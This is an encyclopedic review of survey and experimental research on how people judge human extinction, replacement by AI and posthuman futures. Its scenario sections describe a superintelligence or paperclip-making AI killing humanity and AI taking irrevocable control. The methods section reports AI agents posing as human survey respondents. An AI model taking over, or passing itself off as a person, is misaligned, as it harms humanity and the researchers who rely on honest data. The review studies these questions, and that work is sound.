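# Public attitudes toward human extinction, replacement by AI and posthuman futures

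## Futures without humans and futures with changed humans

Public attitudes toward human extinction and posthuman futures are people's beliefs, feelings and preferences about a world in which humans no longer exist, no longer have control, or have changed a great deal. Philosophers have long argued about such worlds, but psychologists began studying them late. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reported experiments on how bad laypeople think extinction would be. The researchers knew of earlier surveys on whether people expected extinction, but of none on the morality of extinction. Most people in surveys judge extinction bad, and some technologists and philosophers would welcome AI successors. Both facts are hard to interpret without knowing which future people have in mind.

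A successor is any being, biological or artificial, that takes humanity's place. A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans but too different from them to count as human.

### Five futures

In extinction without successors, humans die out and no beings descended from them or made by them carry on. For example, an engineered virus could spread unnoticed for a year and then kill every person on Earth, while animals and plants survive. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, also considers a world where people everywhere freely decide not to have children, so the species disappears without anyone dying early.

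In replacement futures, humans die out or are displaced, and AI systems take their place. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) describes a quiet version in which computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines and the human population then dwindles to zero. In the more familiar, violent version, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) kills everyone within a week by means that people cannot understand, then uses the atoms of their bodies for its own goals.

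Transformation means that humans or their descendants continue to exist but are deeply changed by technology. This could happen gradually through human enhancement, the use of technology to raise a healthy person's abilities above their normal level. For example, parents might edit their children's genes, and the children might connect their brains to the internet and stop ageing, producing a new species within a few generations. Unmodified humans might then die out, or they might live alongside the new species. Torres reports that some enthusiasts call these surviving unmodified humans "legacy humans".

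Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer or copying of a person's mind into a computer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was one of 25 people who signed up in 2018 with Nectome, a company that planned to preserve brains for this purpose. Merger with machines is more gradual, because a person keeps their brain and adds hardware until the hardware does much of the thinking. Suppose a dying woman has her brain scanned, and a program with her memories starts up in a simulated city. Whether she has been transformed, or has died and left a successor, depends on whether the program really is her or only a replica. Uploading could also lead to the replacement of humans later. In a scenario from IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a single uploaded mind clones itself into a society that thinks far faster than biological humans and soon takes over.

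In a handover, humans deliberately give AI lasting control over their future while continuing to exist. For example, after decades of good results, governments might grant an AI system authority over budgets, courts and armies, and make the transfer impossible to undo by a later vote. People would still work, marry and raise children. AI successionism goes further, holding that AI should succeed humanity even if humans then die out.

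People disagree about whether humans could last for long beside more powerful beings. Holders of the "coexistence view" want posthumans to exist without displacing humans. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, finds this implausible, arguing that humans would be useless to the posthumans and would consume resources the posthumans could use themselves. The argument depends on what the posthumans would care about, since beings with some attachment to their makers would have a reason to share those resources. The same question arises if humans hand over control to AI systems, although humans have at least some say in how those systems are designed.

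### Four features

The five futures differ in several ways at once, so a person may prefer one to another for any of several reasons. Four features account for most of the differences that matter in the research.

| Future | Is anyone killed? | Do the successors have minds? | Do they descend from humans or share their values? | Did people choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | Everyone in a catastrophe; nobody if people stop having children | No successors | No successors | Only in the childless version |
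| Replacement | Possibly everyone; nobody if numbers dwindle | Unknown | Built by humans; values may be alien | Usually not, or a few chose for all |
| Transformation through enhancement | Nobody need be | Yes | They descend from humans; values may drift | Often, though children inherit the choice |
| Mind uploading or merger | Disputed, if scanning destroys the brain | Disputed for uploads; yes while the brain survives | Copied from or continuous with particular people | Usually the person concerned |
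| Handover | Nobody | Humans remain; the AI's mind is an open question | Humans remain; the AI's values depend on its design | Yes at first; later generations cannot revoke it |

The philosopher David Benatar, who holds that bringing anyone into existence harms them, separates "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, voluntary kind. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) draws a related distinction between Going Extinct, the process of dying out, and Being Extinct, the condition that follows. People who mind only the suffering and early deaths have no objection to a last generation that freely chooses not to have children, but those who mourn the people who will never live object strongly, however gentle the process.

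Whatever succeeds humanity may or may not be conscious. Torres illustrates the difference with two worlds that look identical, down to the music and the conversations in bars, except that nobody in one of them has any conscious experience. Many futurists would call that world worthless, and by the same reasoning a planet of unconscious machines would be no better than an empty one. It is hard to test how this affects people's attitudes, because participants may not believe a written scenario that says the machines are conscious.

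Descent from humans and shared human values often go together, but they need not. Torres distinguishes people in the technology industry who want posthumans to be "extensions of us" from those who would build autonomous AI from scratch and let it displace humanity. However, an AI built from scratch could hold recognisably human values, and distant biological descendants could reject all of them. Some writers also extend the word "descendant" to machines because humans made them.

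Whether a future counts as chosen depends on who gets to choose. A couple deciding against children, a parliament voting for a handover to AI and a company releasing a superintelligence all make choices, but almost everyone affected by the company's choice has no part in it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* contrasts pessimists and radical environmentalists, most of whom insist that extinction be voluntary, with champions of AI succession, whose view is compatible with a takeover against people's will.

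### What "human extinction" can name

Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If genetically modified posthumans outlive the last unmodified human, the extinction is terminal but not final.

Torres adds normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The standard example is an AI that aims to make paperclips and kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. Humans die out but the AI survives as a successor, so this is terminal but not final extinction. It is also normative extinction if a universe of paperclips lacks what makes a future worth having.

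Definitions of "humanity" differ just as widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving great weight to the far future, count as human any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres points out that under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence could destroy every member of our species without causing human extinction. Two people can therefore agree that "human extinction" must not happen even if one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it. Torres is a committed critic of transhumanism and classes much of it as "pro-extinctionist". That label is contentious because many of the people it covers expect to take part in the posthuman future, but the categories do not depend on the label.

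This ambiguity also affects survey questions. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about humanity going extinct "such that no human being will ever live anymore". This wording specifies terminal extinction but not whether anything comes after humans. It also leaves the cause open, and most participants assumed a catastrophe that killed all living humans and involved a great deal of suffering. Their answers are good evidence of attitudes toward that kind of event, but much weaker evidence of attitudes toward a slow decline or replacement by machines.

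### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. In a passage that Torres quotes, Bostrom describes human nature as "a work-in-progress, a half-baked beginning". Transhumanists see posthumans as beings that people might one day become.

Academic posthumanism, despite its name, is about how people understand themselves now, and it requires no new technology. It criticises the habit of placing humans at the centre of thought and value, as rational individuals set apart from animals, machines and their surroundings. It developed in literary studies, philosophy and cultural theory, among scholars such as Katherine Hayles, Rosi Braidotti and Cary Wolfe. Many posthumanists are hostile to transhumanism because they think it keeps the old ideal of the self-mastering individual and only adds technology to enhance that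 individual. Hayles, for example, objected to the idea that a mind could leave its body.

### How researchers measure attitudes

To estimate what share of a country holds a view, pollsters need a representative sample, one that resembles the population. They usually draw addresses or telephone numbers at random and invite the people they reach to join a panel. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses such a panel, with 1,320 US adults in its summer wave. A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach, typically people who have signed up to a website that pays for answers. Most psychological experiments on extinction use convenience samples because they are cheap and quick.

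Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared answers from six online samples, totaling nearly 30,000 US adults surveyed in 2021, with 28 benchmarks from official data. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the randomly recruited panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Part of the error came from people who agree to anything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents answered yes to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the random panels. Small minorities in opt-in surveys are therefore uncertain. Of the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed in 2022, 6.5% said that extinction would be good, and a few careless answers could make up a good part of a group that size, even after the researchers removed people who failed an attention check. Random recruitment doesn't guarantee accuracy either.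 Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that it is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy, though they work for a survey firm that also sells opt-in samples.

A newer worry is that some respondents are AI agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran detection tests on seven platforms and found that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The lowest rate, on Prolific, did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. Coleman and colleagues recruited their American participants on Prolific, and their studies date from 2022 to 2024, before the recent generation of agents. The problem is worse for new surveys about AI because the suspect answers can bias the results in one direction. Respondents who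 failed the tests rated using AI to fill in surveys as more ethical than other respondents did. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, think that earlier warnings about contamination were overstated; one of them is employed by Prolific.

Experiments can test what changes people's judgement. Schubert and colleagues randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. A control group compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Another group read the same text, except that the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text. The sterility version removes the killing but keeps the extinction, so comparing the two groups can show how much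 the killing matters to people's judgement.

Few scenarios isolate a single feature this well. For example, another group read that survivors would have a very long and very happy future, which both draws attention to the long term and makes it attractive. The researchers therefore added a group whose text only drew attention to it. An unrepresentative sample distorts these comparisons less than it distorts a poll's percentages, because every group shares the same bias, but it can still matter. The sterility text made a clear difference among the British participants, while among 855 Americans the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

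Researchers can directly compare attitudes toward different futures by randomly assigning some people to read about replacement and others to read about transformation. Comparing a figure from a study of uploading with one from a study of extinction allows only an inference, because the studies also differ in participants, wording and year.

"Attitude" covers at least four things that people can hold separately: thinking an event likely, fearing it, judging it bad, and supporting a policy to prevent it. In two of the studies by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%. The mean in one of them was 20%, because a minority gave very high figures. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race. They could be concerned because they think the risk is high, or because they think it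 is low but are horrified by the outcome.

Many people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction still don't consider AI a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters polled in mid-2026 thought extinction from AI likely, while only 6% named AI among their two top issues. The figures don't support the title's claim that these voters don't care, since a person can care about a danger and still put the cost of living and healthcare first. Support for prevention also depends on whether people are asked to compare it with other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 62.7% of their American participants agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, but a later American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind law and order and ahead of transportation.

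## How bad people think human extinction would be

Extinction could be bad for two reasons. It would kill the people alive at the time, early and perhaps painfully. It would also prevent the lives of all the people who might have been born later, and whatever they would have enjoyed, discovered or made. Fanciullo (2024) illustrates the second loss by supposing that humanity had ended in 1900, in which case the world would lack everything good that people born since then have brought into it.

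The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a comparison that can separate the two reasons for thinking extinction is bad. Simply asking people whether it is bad cannot separate them, because a person who cares about either loss will say yes.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people will rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and 99% dead than between 99% and 100% dead, but he thought the second difference was very much greater.

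Anyone who counts only the victims should agree with the majority. In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds only another 80 million. Counting future people reverses the comparison, because 80 million survivors could rebuild and have descendants. Parfit noted that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Nick Bostrom has estimated that at least 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives of normal length are possible, more than a million for every person now alive.

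People differ on what would be lost if extinction cut off humanity's future. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would regret the lost happiness. Parfit described a second group who see little value in a sum of happiness and would regret the lost achievements in science, the arts and justice. He expected the greatest progress in non-religious ethics, which he considered a very young subject. Coghlan (2014), in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, finds this parochial and adds literature, architecture, medicine and the diversity of human cultures. Coghlan also reports the philosopher R. M. Hare's objection that such things are personal ideals that matter only because somebody prefers them, so losing Bach would not matter if nobody were left to miss him.

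### Testing Parfit's prediction

Schubert and colleagues were the first to test whether most people disagree with Parfit. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations of its own. They did not specify what caused the catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% so that participants would find a recovery believable.

Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who put no catastrophe first and everyone dying last then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad". In the British control group, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking, but only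 50 of those 213 found extinction uniquely bad. Most judged the first difference to be greater, as Parfit had predicted.

Four other British groups, each of about 250 people, read altered versions. The researchers then repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

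| Version of the three outcomes | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: a catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| It makes 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Control, plus a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Survival leads to a very long, utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

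People can care a great deal about the future without being among the 23% in the control group. Suppose someone counts each death equally and thinks losing the future is as bad as another four billion deaths. With eight billion people alive, the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dead is 6.4 billion deaths. The gap between 80% and 100% dead is 1.6 billion deaths plus the lost future, which this person counts as equivalent to 5.6 billion deaths. They would therefore say the first gap is larger. The question shows which loss people think is larger, but not how large they think either one is.

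### What each change of wording does

The zebra version reduces sympathy for the victims and removes any threat to the participants and their families. Zebras also won't go on to produce science or a just society, so the people who found zebra extinction uniquely bad presumably valued the survival of the species itself. But saving species is a familiar cause. In a 2022 YouGov poll, 74% of American adults supported scientists' efforts to prevent animal extinctions. Participants may have applied a rule they had learned from conservation that they might not apply to their own species.

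Sterility is a closer comparison, because the victims are still human. The share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad doubled when the scenario involved sterility instead of killing. This scenario still harms living people, though. Many would grieve at being unable to have children, and the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has used a similar infertility scenario to argue that people's own lives depend on there being a next generation.

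The American rise, from 19% to 29%, just missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). A rough calculation from the published counts puts the true increase between almost nothing and about 20 percentage points for Americans, and between about 14 and 32 points for the British sample. The killing probably matters in both countries, but how much it matters to Americans is very uncertain.

Participants who got the reminder still considered scenarios in which people were killed, but they also read that humanity could have a long future if it avoided extinction, even after a catastrophe that killed many people. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, described this as highlighting inferences that people could have made for themselves. On that reading, many people in the control group would have given the future more weight if they had thought of it. Alternatively,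 some participants may have doubted that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people until they read that it could. Some may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the text asked them outright to consider the long-term consequences, with those words in bold.

In the utopian version, the future is good as well as long. War, crime and depression disappear, and humanity reaches this state whether or not 80% of people die along the way. The first two outcomes then differ only in the deaths and the delay, while extinction means losing everything. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The happiness, the guaranteed recovery or the mention of lost culture could therefore explain the extra 27 points over the reminder in both countries. Schubert acknowledged that this was a very strong manipulation and that a milder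 one might persuade fewer people. Even with this version, about a quarter of the British group judged the death of 80% of humanity to be the larger loss.

Only people who gave the expected ranking answered the main question. This could distort the comparison, because the texts may have affected who gave that ranking. The restriction excluded 22% of the reminder group but only 10% of the zebra group. As a share of everyone assigned to each British group, the results are 19% for the control, 40% for zebras, 38% for sterility, 39% for the reminder and 67% for utopia. The large differences remain, but the zebra, sterility and reminder results are almost the same, so the study gives no reason to think that a reminder works better than removing the killing.

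### Beliefs about the future

Telling people about a utopia changes their answers partly because few expect one. In a separate study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked how good the future would be if humanity survived. The average answer was 4.5 on a scale where 4 meant about as good as the present and 7 meant much better. People who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. Schubert took this pessimism as good news for those who want to prevent extinction, arguing that information can correct a factual belief more easily than a moral conviction. His argument assumes the pessimists are mistaken, which he supported by pointing to two centuries of economic growth, but past growth is limited evidence about the next thousand years.

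Some people take the long-term future into account without being prompted. The researchers recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, mostly through the newsletter and social media groups of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the control version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking (86%) found extinction uniquely bad. In the utopian version the share was 95%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that this judgement may motivate people to work on preventing extinction. It could equally result from that work, since Parfit's argument is well known in these groups.

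Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad in both the British and American samples. The study didn't assign anyone to think harder, so this correlation is consistent with the idea that thinking harder moves people toward Parfit's view but doesn't establish it. In a blog post about the results, Schubert concluded only that lay judgements about extinction are unstable, probably because the questions are difficult and most people have hardly considered them.

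### How many people call extinction bad

When 183 Americans were asked to call human extinction either "bad" or "not bad", 78% called it bad. The share was somewhat lower in surveys by Coleman and colleagues, which offered three answers.

| If humans went extinct in the next 100 years, it would be | US, 2022 (185 people) | China, 2023 (143 people) | US, 2024 (251 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.1% |
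| Neither good nor bad | 24.9% | 21.0% | 27.1% |
| Good | 6.5% | 9.1% | 6.8% |

The American and Chinese figures are surprisingly close for two such different countries. But the Chinese sample was small and came from an online panel, so it is weak evidence of what older or rural people in China think. Also, 59 of the 202 people recruited in China failed the attention check, compared with 13 of 198 in the 2022 American survey.

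Coleman and colleagues also asked the Americans in the 2022 survey to rate how strong each reason on a list was. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for calling extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Two of these concern the future, which seems to conflict with the British experiment, where most people in the control group gave more weight to the immediate deaths. But the list, like the reminder, presented reasons that participants might not have thought of themselves. They could sincerely rate such a reason as strong without weighing it against billions of deaths.

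Participants rated a painful extinction as worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless extinction bad. Pain therefore accounts for part of their objection. A painless extinction could still involve killing everyone, however, so this comparison does not isolate the loss of the future the way the sterility version does.

Laypeople also seem to value humanity's continuation for more than the happiness it brings. In the conference poster *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues described a choice between a million people at a time for 300,000 years and a billion people at a time for 300 years. Both histories contain the same number of people and the same total happiness, but participants preferred the longer one. A classical utilitarian would be indifferent, whereas someone who wants human progress to continue has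 a reason to choose the longer history. The researchers suspect that knowing humanity will last gives people a sense of personal meaning, and planned to test this in a further study.

### How likely people think extinction is

Most people do not think human extinction is almost impossible, so that belief would not explain why they give preventing it low priority. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 15% in China and 5% in the United States, a difference that was not statistically significant. About three-quarters of people in each country gave an estimate of at least 1%.

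An earlier survey gave a similar figure. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a report by a research intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed 395 Americans online in 2018 and found median estimates of the chance of human extinction of 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. Asking whether humans would "go extinct" or "be wiped out" made no difference to the estimates.

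Other surveys have found much higher estimates. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in early 2013. On average, respondents put the chance of human extinction in the next 100 years at 25%, and 24% of them put it at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey. That share was highest in the United States (30%) and lowest in Britain (19%).

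The answer format probably explains some of the gap. Randle and Eckersley used an eleven-point scale whose lowest option was "no chance, almost no chance", so a person who thought the risk was one in ten thousand could not give that figure. The 2018 participants could type any percentage. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg offered online participants a list with several options below 1%. The median answer ranged from less than a thousandth of a percent to 1% across several rounds, even when the wording stayed the same.

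People appear less alarmed in polls that ask when extinction will happen and allow them to say they don't know. In YouGov's 2022 poll of 1,000 American adults, only 7% expected extinction within 100 years, while 48% expected it eventually, 21% said it would never happen and 31% were unsure. *Beliefs about Human Extinction* (Tonn, 2009), an older web survey of almost 600 people, found that 45% believed humans would become extinct, many of whom thought it would happen in 500 to 1,000 years or later. These results are compatible with a median estimate of 5%, since someone who gives an event a 5% chance does not expect it to happen.

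All these numbers may be less reliable than they look. In the 2018 survey, 49 participants volunteered that they rarely or never think about human extinction. Yet the median confidence in the 100-year estimate was 65 out of 100, and many people said they were totally sure.

### Why prevention does not become the top priority

Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to deserve the very highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Most respondents (71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese) gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk.

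This seems inconsistent with the fact that 62.7% of the same Americans agreed that prevention should have that priority. At least a third of the sample must have given both answers. People can easily agree with a statement about preventing extinction, but they seldom do the kind of reasoning needed to name a threshold.

The researchers compared these answers with expected value theory, under which people should multiply the probability of each outcome by its value and choose the action with the highest total. By that standard, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than saving one life for certain. A 5% risk of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people now alive, before counting future generations. Because the expected harm to living people is already so large, neglect of the future cannot fully explain why people rank extinction below healthcare and education.

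A feeling of helplessness does not seem to explain it either. In the 2022 survey, 92% of the American participants thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, and participants in the 2024 survey rated governments as the most capable of doing so. The median participant in 2022 thought that 11% of global income should go to reducing extinction risks and that 2% currently does. But a slight reduction might not justify a huge effort, and the surveys did not measure how much risk participants thought a given amount of money would remove.

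Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of getting people to give preventing extinction a higher priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be to deserve the highest priority. Then everyone answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. The researchers hoped thinking about the city first would make the far greater stakes of extinction obvious. The city question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants then chose between spending limited resources on preventing extinction and on five other issues, such as healthcare and education, the two groups gave nearly the same answers. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64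 with it.

The researchers infer that people do not derive their priorities mainly from their stated thresholds and estimates, but the experiment was a weak test of this. After the city question, 63% of people still had a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, down from 75%, so only about one person in eight had gained a new reason, by their own standards, to put extinction first. If each of those people had moved up a full point on the scale, the average would have risen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

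The other attempt was an experiment with 568 Americans, in which one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected values, using examples such as a volcano that is unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. Most learned the method (85% answered at least two of three practice problems correctly), and the researchers told them to apply it to the questions that followed. Neither their priorities (−0.69 against −0.68) nor their thresholds differed from those of the untrained group. The training did lower their estimates of the chance of extinction, from a median of 12% to 5%. A lower probability reduces the expected loss, which weakens the case for prevention that the training was meant to strengthen. It is unclear why the estimates fell, but the examples of rare disasters may have made small probabilities seem more natural.

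The training also covered how to multiply, but not how bad extinction is. A participant who cares mainly about present suffering could apply the method correctly and still put healthcare first. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not properly measure how much more people care about those already alive, and mention other possible explanations, including that participants failed to transfer the method from volcanoes to extinction.

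*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same research, described people's priorities in its abstract as "relatively fixed". The published article offers this as one of several plausible explanations. A comparison between the two experiments counts against it. The untrained group in March 2023 favoured the other issues (−0.68), whereas the January participants who had not seen the city question favoured preventing extinction (0.54). Both groups were Americans from the same recruitment website, answering on the same scale. The difference of 1.2 points is about twelve times the effect of the city question. The January participants had just read about a risk that would certainly kill the entire world's population, while the March participants had been estimating how likely extinction was. That may have pushed the answers apart, although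 participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments. People's priorities may therefore depend on how the questions are framed, even if they resist arguments.

Surveys by other researchers also find only a weak link between thinking extinction is likely and wanting to act. In the 2018 survey, the correlation between people's estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years and the priority they wanted government to give the problem was 0.18. Randle and Eckersley asked people whether they agreed that "we need to transform our worldview and way of life" for a better future. Of those who put the chance of humans being wiped out at 50% or more, 77% agreed, compared with 78% of everyone else. The first group was more likely to agree that the outlook was so grim that they should focus on themselves and their loved ones (60% against 44%).

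### People who find extinction neutral or good

In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 12 respondents in the 2022 American survey, 13 in China and 17 in the 2024 American survey called extinction good. These groups are too small to support claims about who holds the view or why.

Some of the neutrality seems weakly held. In the 2024 survey, 66% chose "bad" from the three options, but 74% then answered above the midpoint on a scale from "not bad at all" to "extremely bad". At least 19 of the 251 participants therefore did not choose "bad" at first but then rated extinction above the midpoint. Participants could not use the scale to say that extinction would be good, which may have led some of them to give higher ratings.

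People can also have coherent reasons to be neutral about extinction, for example if they think that nobody loses anything by never being born. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence, Americans' answers averaged 4.5 out of 7, just above the midpoint. Those who thought it does were somewhat more likely to call extinction bad, but the correlation was only 0.22, so this belief explains little of the disagreement about extinction.

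Antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring people into existence, favor extinction rather than being neutral about it. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes the strictest form of their position, in which choosing extinction would be obligatory even if all the future people would have been happy and their existence would have made nobody else worse off. Few survey participants probably hold so strict a view. Others may think that animals would be better off without humans, or that human life contains too much suffering.

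Schubert and colleagues asked Oxford students to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that a fifth of humanity survives, and everyone dying. A third of the control group did not rank no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst. In a utopian version, in which survivors were certain to recover, the share was only 15%. Some students may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to live on in a ruined world. Schubert warned against reading much into such answers, because online surveys always produce some that are hard to understand. ORI's *The End of the World*, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, is due to run nationally representative surveys by 2028 and allows for the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or welcome it.

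### The extinctions that people imagine

People mostly imagine humanity ending in disasters that would leave no successor. In mid-2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. In results weighted to match the population, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. Only 9% named AI, the one common answer that could become humanity's successor. In American surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, however, the share naming AI has risen from 7% in late 2022 to 24%.

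Neither Schubert and colleagues nor Coleman and colleagues included a successor in their main scenarios. The catastrophes in the British and American experiments kill people or make them sterile. Coleman and colleagues listed advanced AI among the possible causes of extinction in their two experiments, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics, but did not say whether the AI would survive or what it would be like. The utopian version comes closest to excluding a successor because it states that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever, which rules out machines that preserve them.

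## Whether it matters who or what comes after us

How people judge a successor depends on what they hoped the future would contain, since a successor could continue some of those things and not others. Machines that preserved human knowledge might console someone who regrets the end of science, but they would not console someone who regrets that there will be no more children.

### What a successor could carry on

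*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on which AI systems would make acceptable heirs to humanity, describes the permanent disappearance of consciousness from the universe as perhaps a total loss. The essay also favors heirs that are many distinct individuals and care about art, philosophy and science. Intelligence does not guarantee any of this. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics to improve its machines but would have no use for music.

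Human culture could also survive without conscious heirs. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose that a humanity close to extinction should build humanoid robots as its heirs. They want the robots to be at least sentient or rational, but add that even robots without conscious experience could pass human knowledge on to any extraterrestrials who later reached Earth. Until then, the knowledge those robots preserved would be of little use.

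Successors might remember humans without resembling them. In the essay's hopeful story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and think fondly of their human ancestors, but humans could not understand their art any more than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In its pessimistic story, the paperclip-maker destroys every record of human history because it can use the atoms.

Other people care about family descent. *Why I am not a successionist*, a forum post, accepts very gradual human improvement if each generation endorses the next and nobody is "replaced" at any particular moment. It contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Because the llamas have minds and good values, the example seems to show that descent matters in its own right. However, a reader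 could object to the sterilisation alone, since the chimpanzees presumably didn't agree to it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a successor needs a human body to count as one of us. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, imagines descendants who belong to a new species but still speak some of our languages and enjoy our books, and suspects that at least some researchers on existential risk would not call this our extinction. The answer depends partly on what a person is. If we are biological organisms, no machine without a living body could be one of us, but if we are minds, a machine might qualify, provided that the right kind of mind can run on a computer. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", because it may matter to people that those who carry on have human bodies. Sauchelli replies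 that she needs to explain why that bodily kinship should matter.

The evidence on which of these things the public values is indirect. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, two of the reasons Americans rated most highly were preserving human progress and the duty to protect future generations. A machine civilisation might preserve that progress, but the duty would extend to machines only if they count as a future generation. Coleman and colleagues did not ask participants about AI successors, so this is an inference.

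### Scheffler's two scenarios

In *The Afterlife*, lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argued that much of the value of people's present activities depends on other people living after them. By "afterlife" he meant only that human life on Earth continues after one's own death.

Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He predicts that most would feel profound dismay. Few would be indifferent just because they would already be dead, or add up the joy and suffering the asteroid prevents to decide whether to welcome it. Many of their activities would also come to seem less worth doing. His main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away and would mostly help patients long into the future, so the asteroid makes success unlikely and would remove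 most of the benefit. Political reform and much building work would seem less worthwhile for similar reasons, and people would probably be less willing to have children. He is less sure about novels and scholarship, and expects personal comfort and pleasure to lose the least appeal.

A researcher's own mortality doesn't have this effect, since people are willing to work on cures they never expect to see. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of others matters more to people than their own.

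The asteroid also kills everyone's surviving friends and relatives, which could explain the dismay on its own. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than 25 years but everyone alive can still live a full life. Suicides rise, apathy spreads, and the government opens pornography shops because people are losing interest even in sex. Scheffler does not rely on these details. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see no reason to continue them and become emotionally detached from them.

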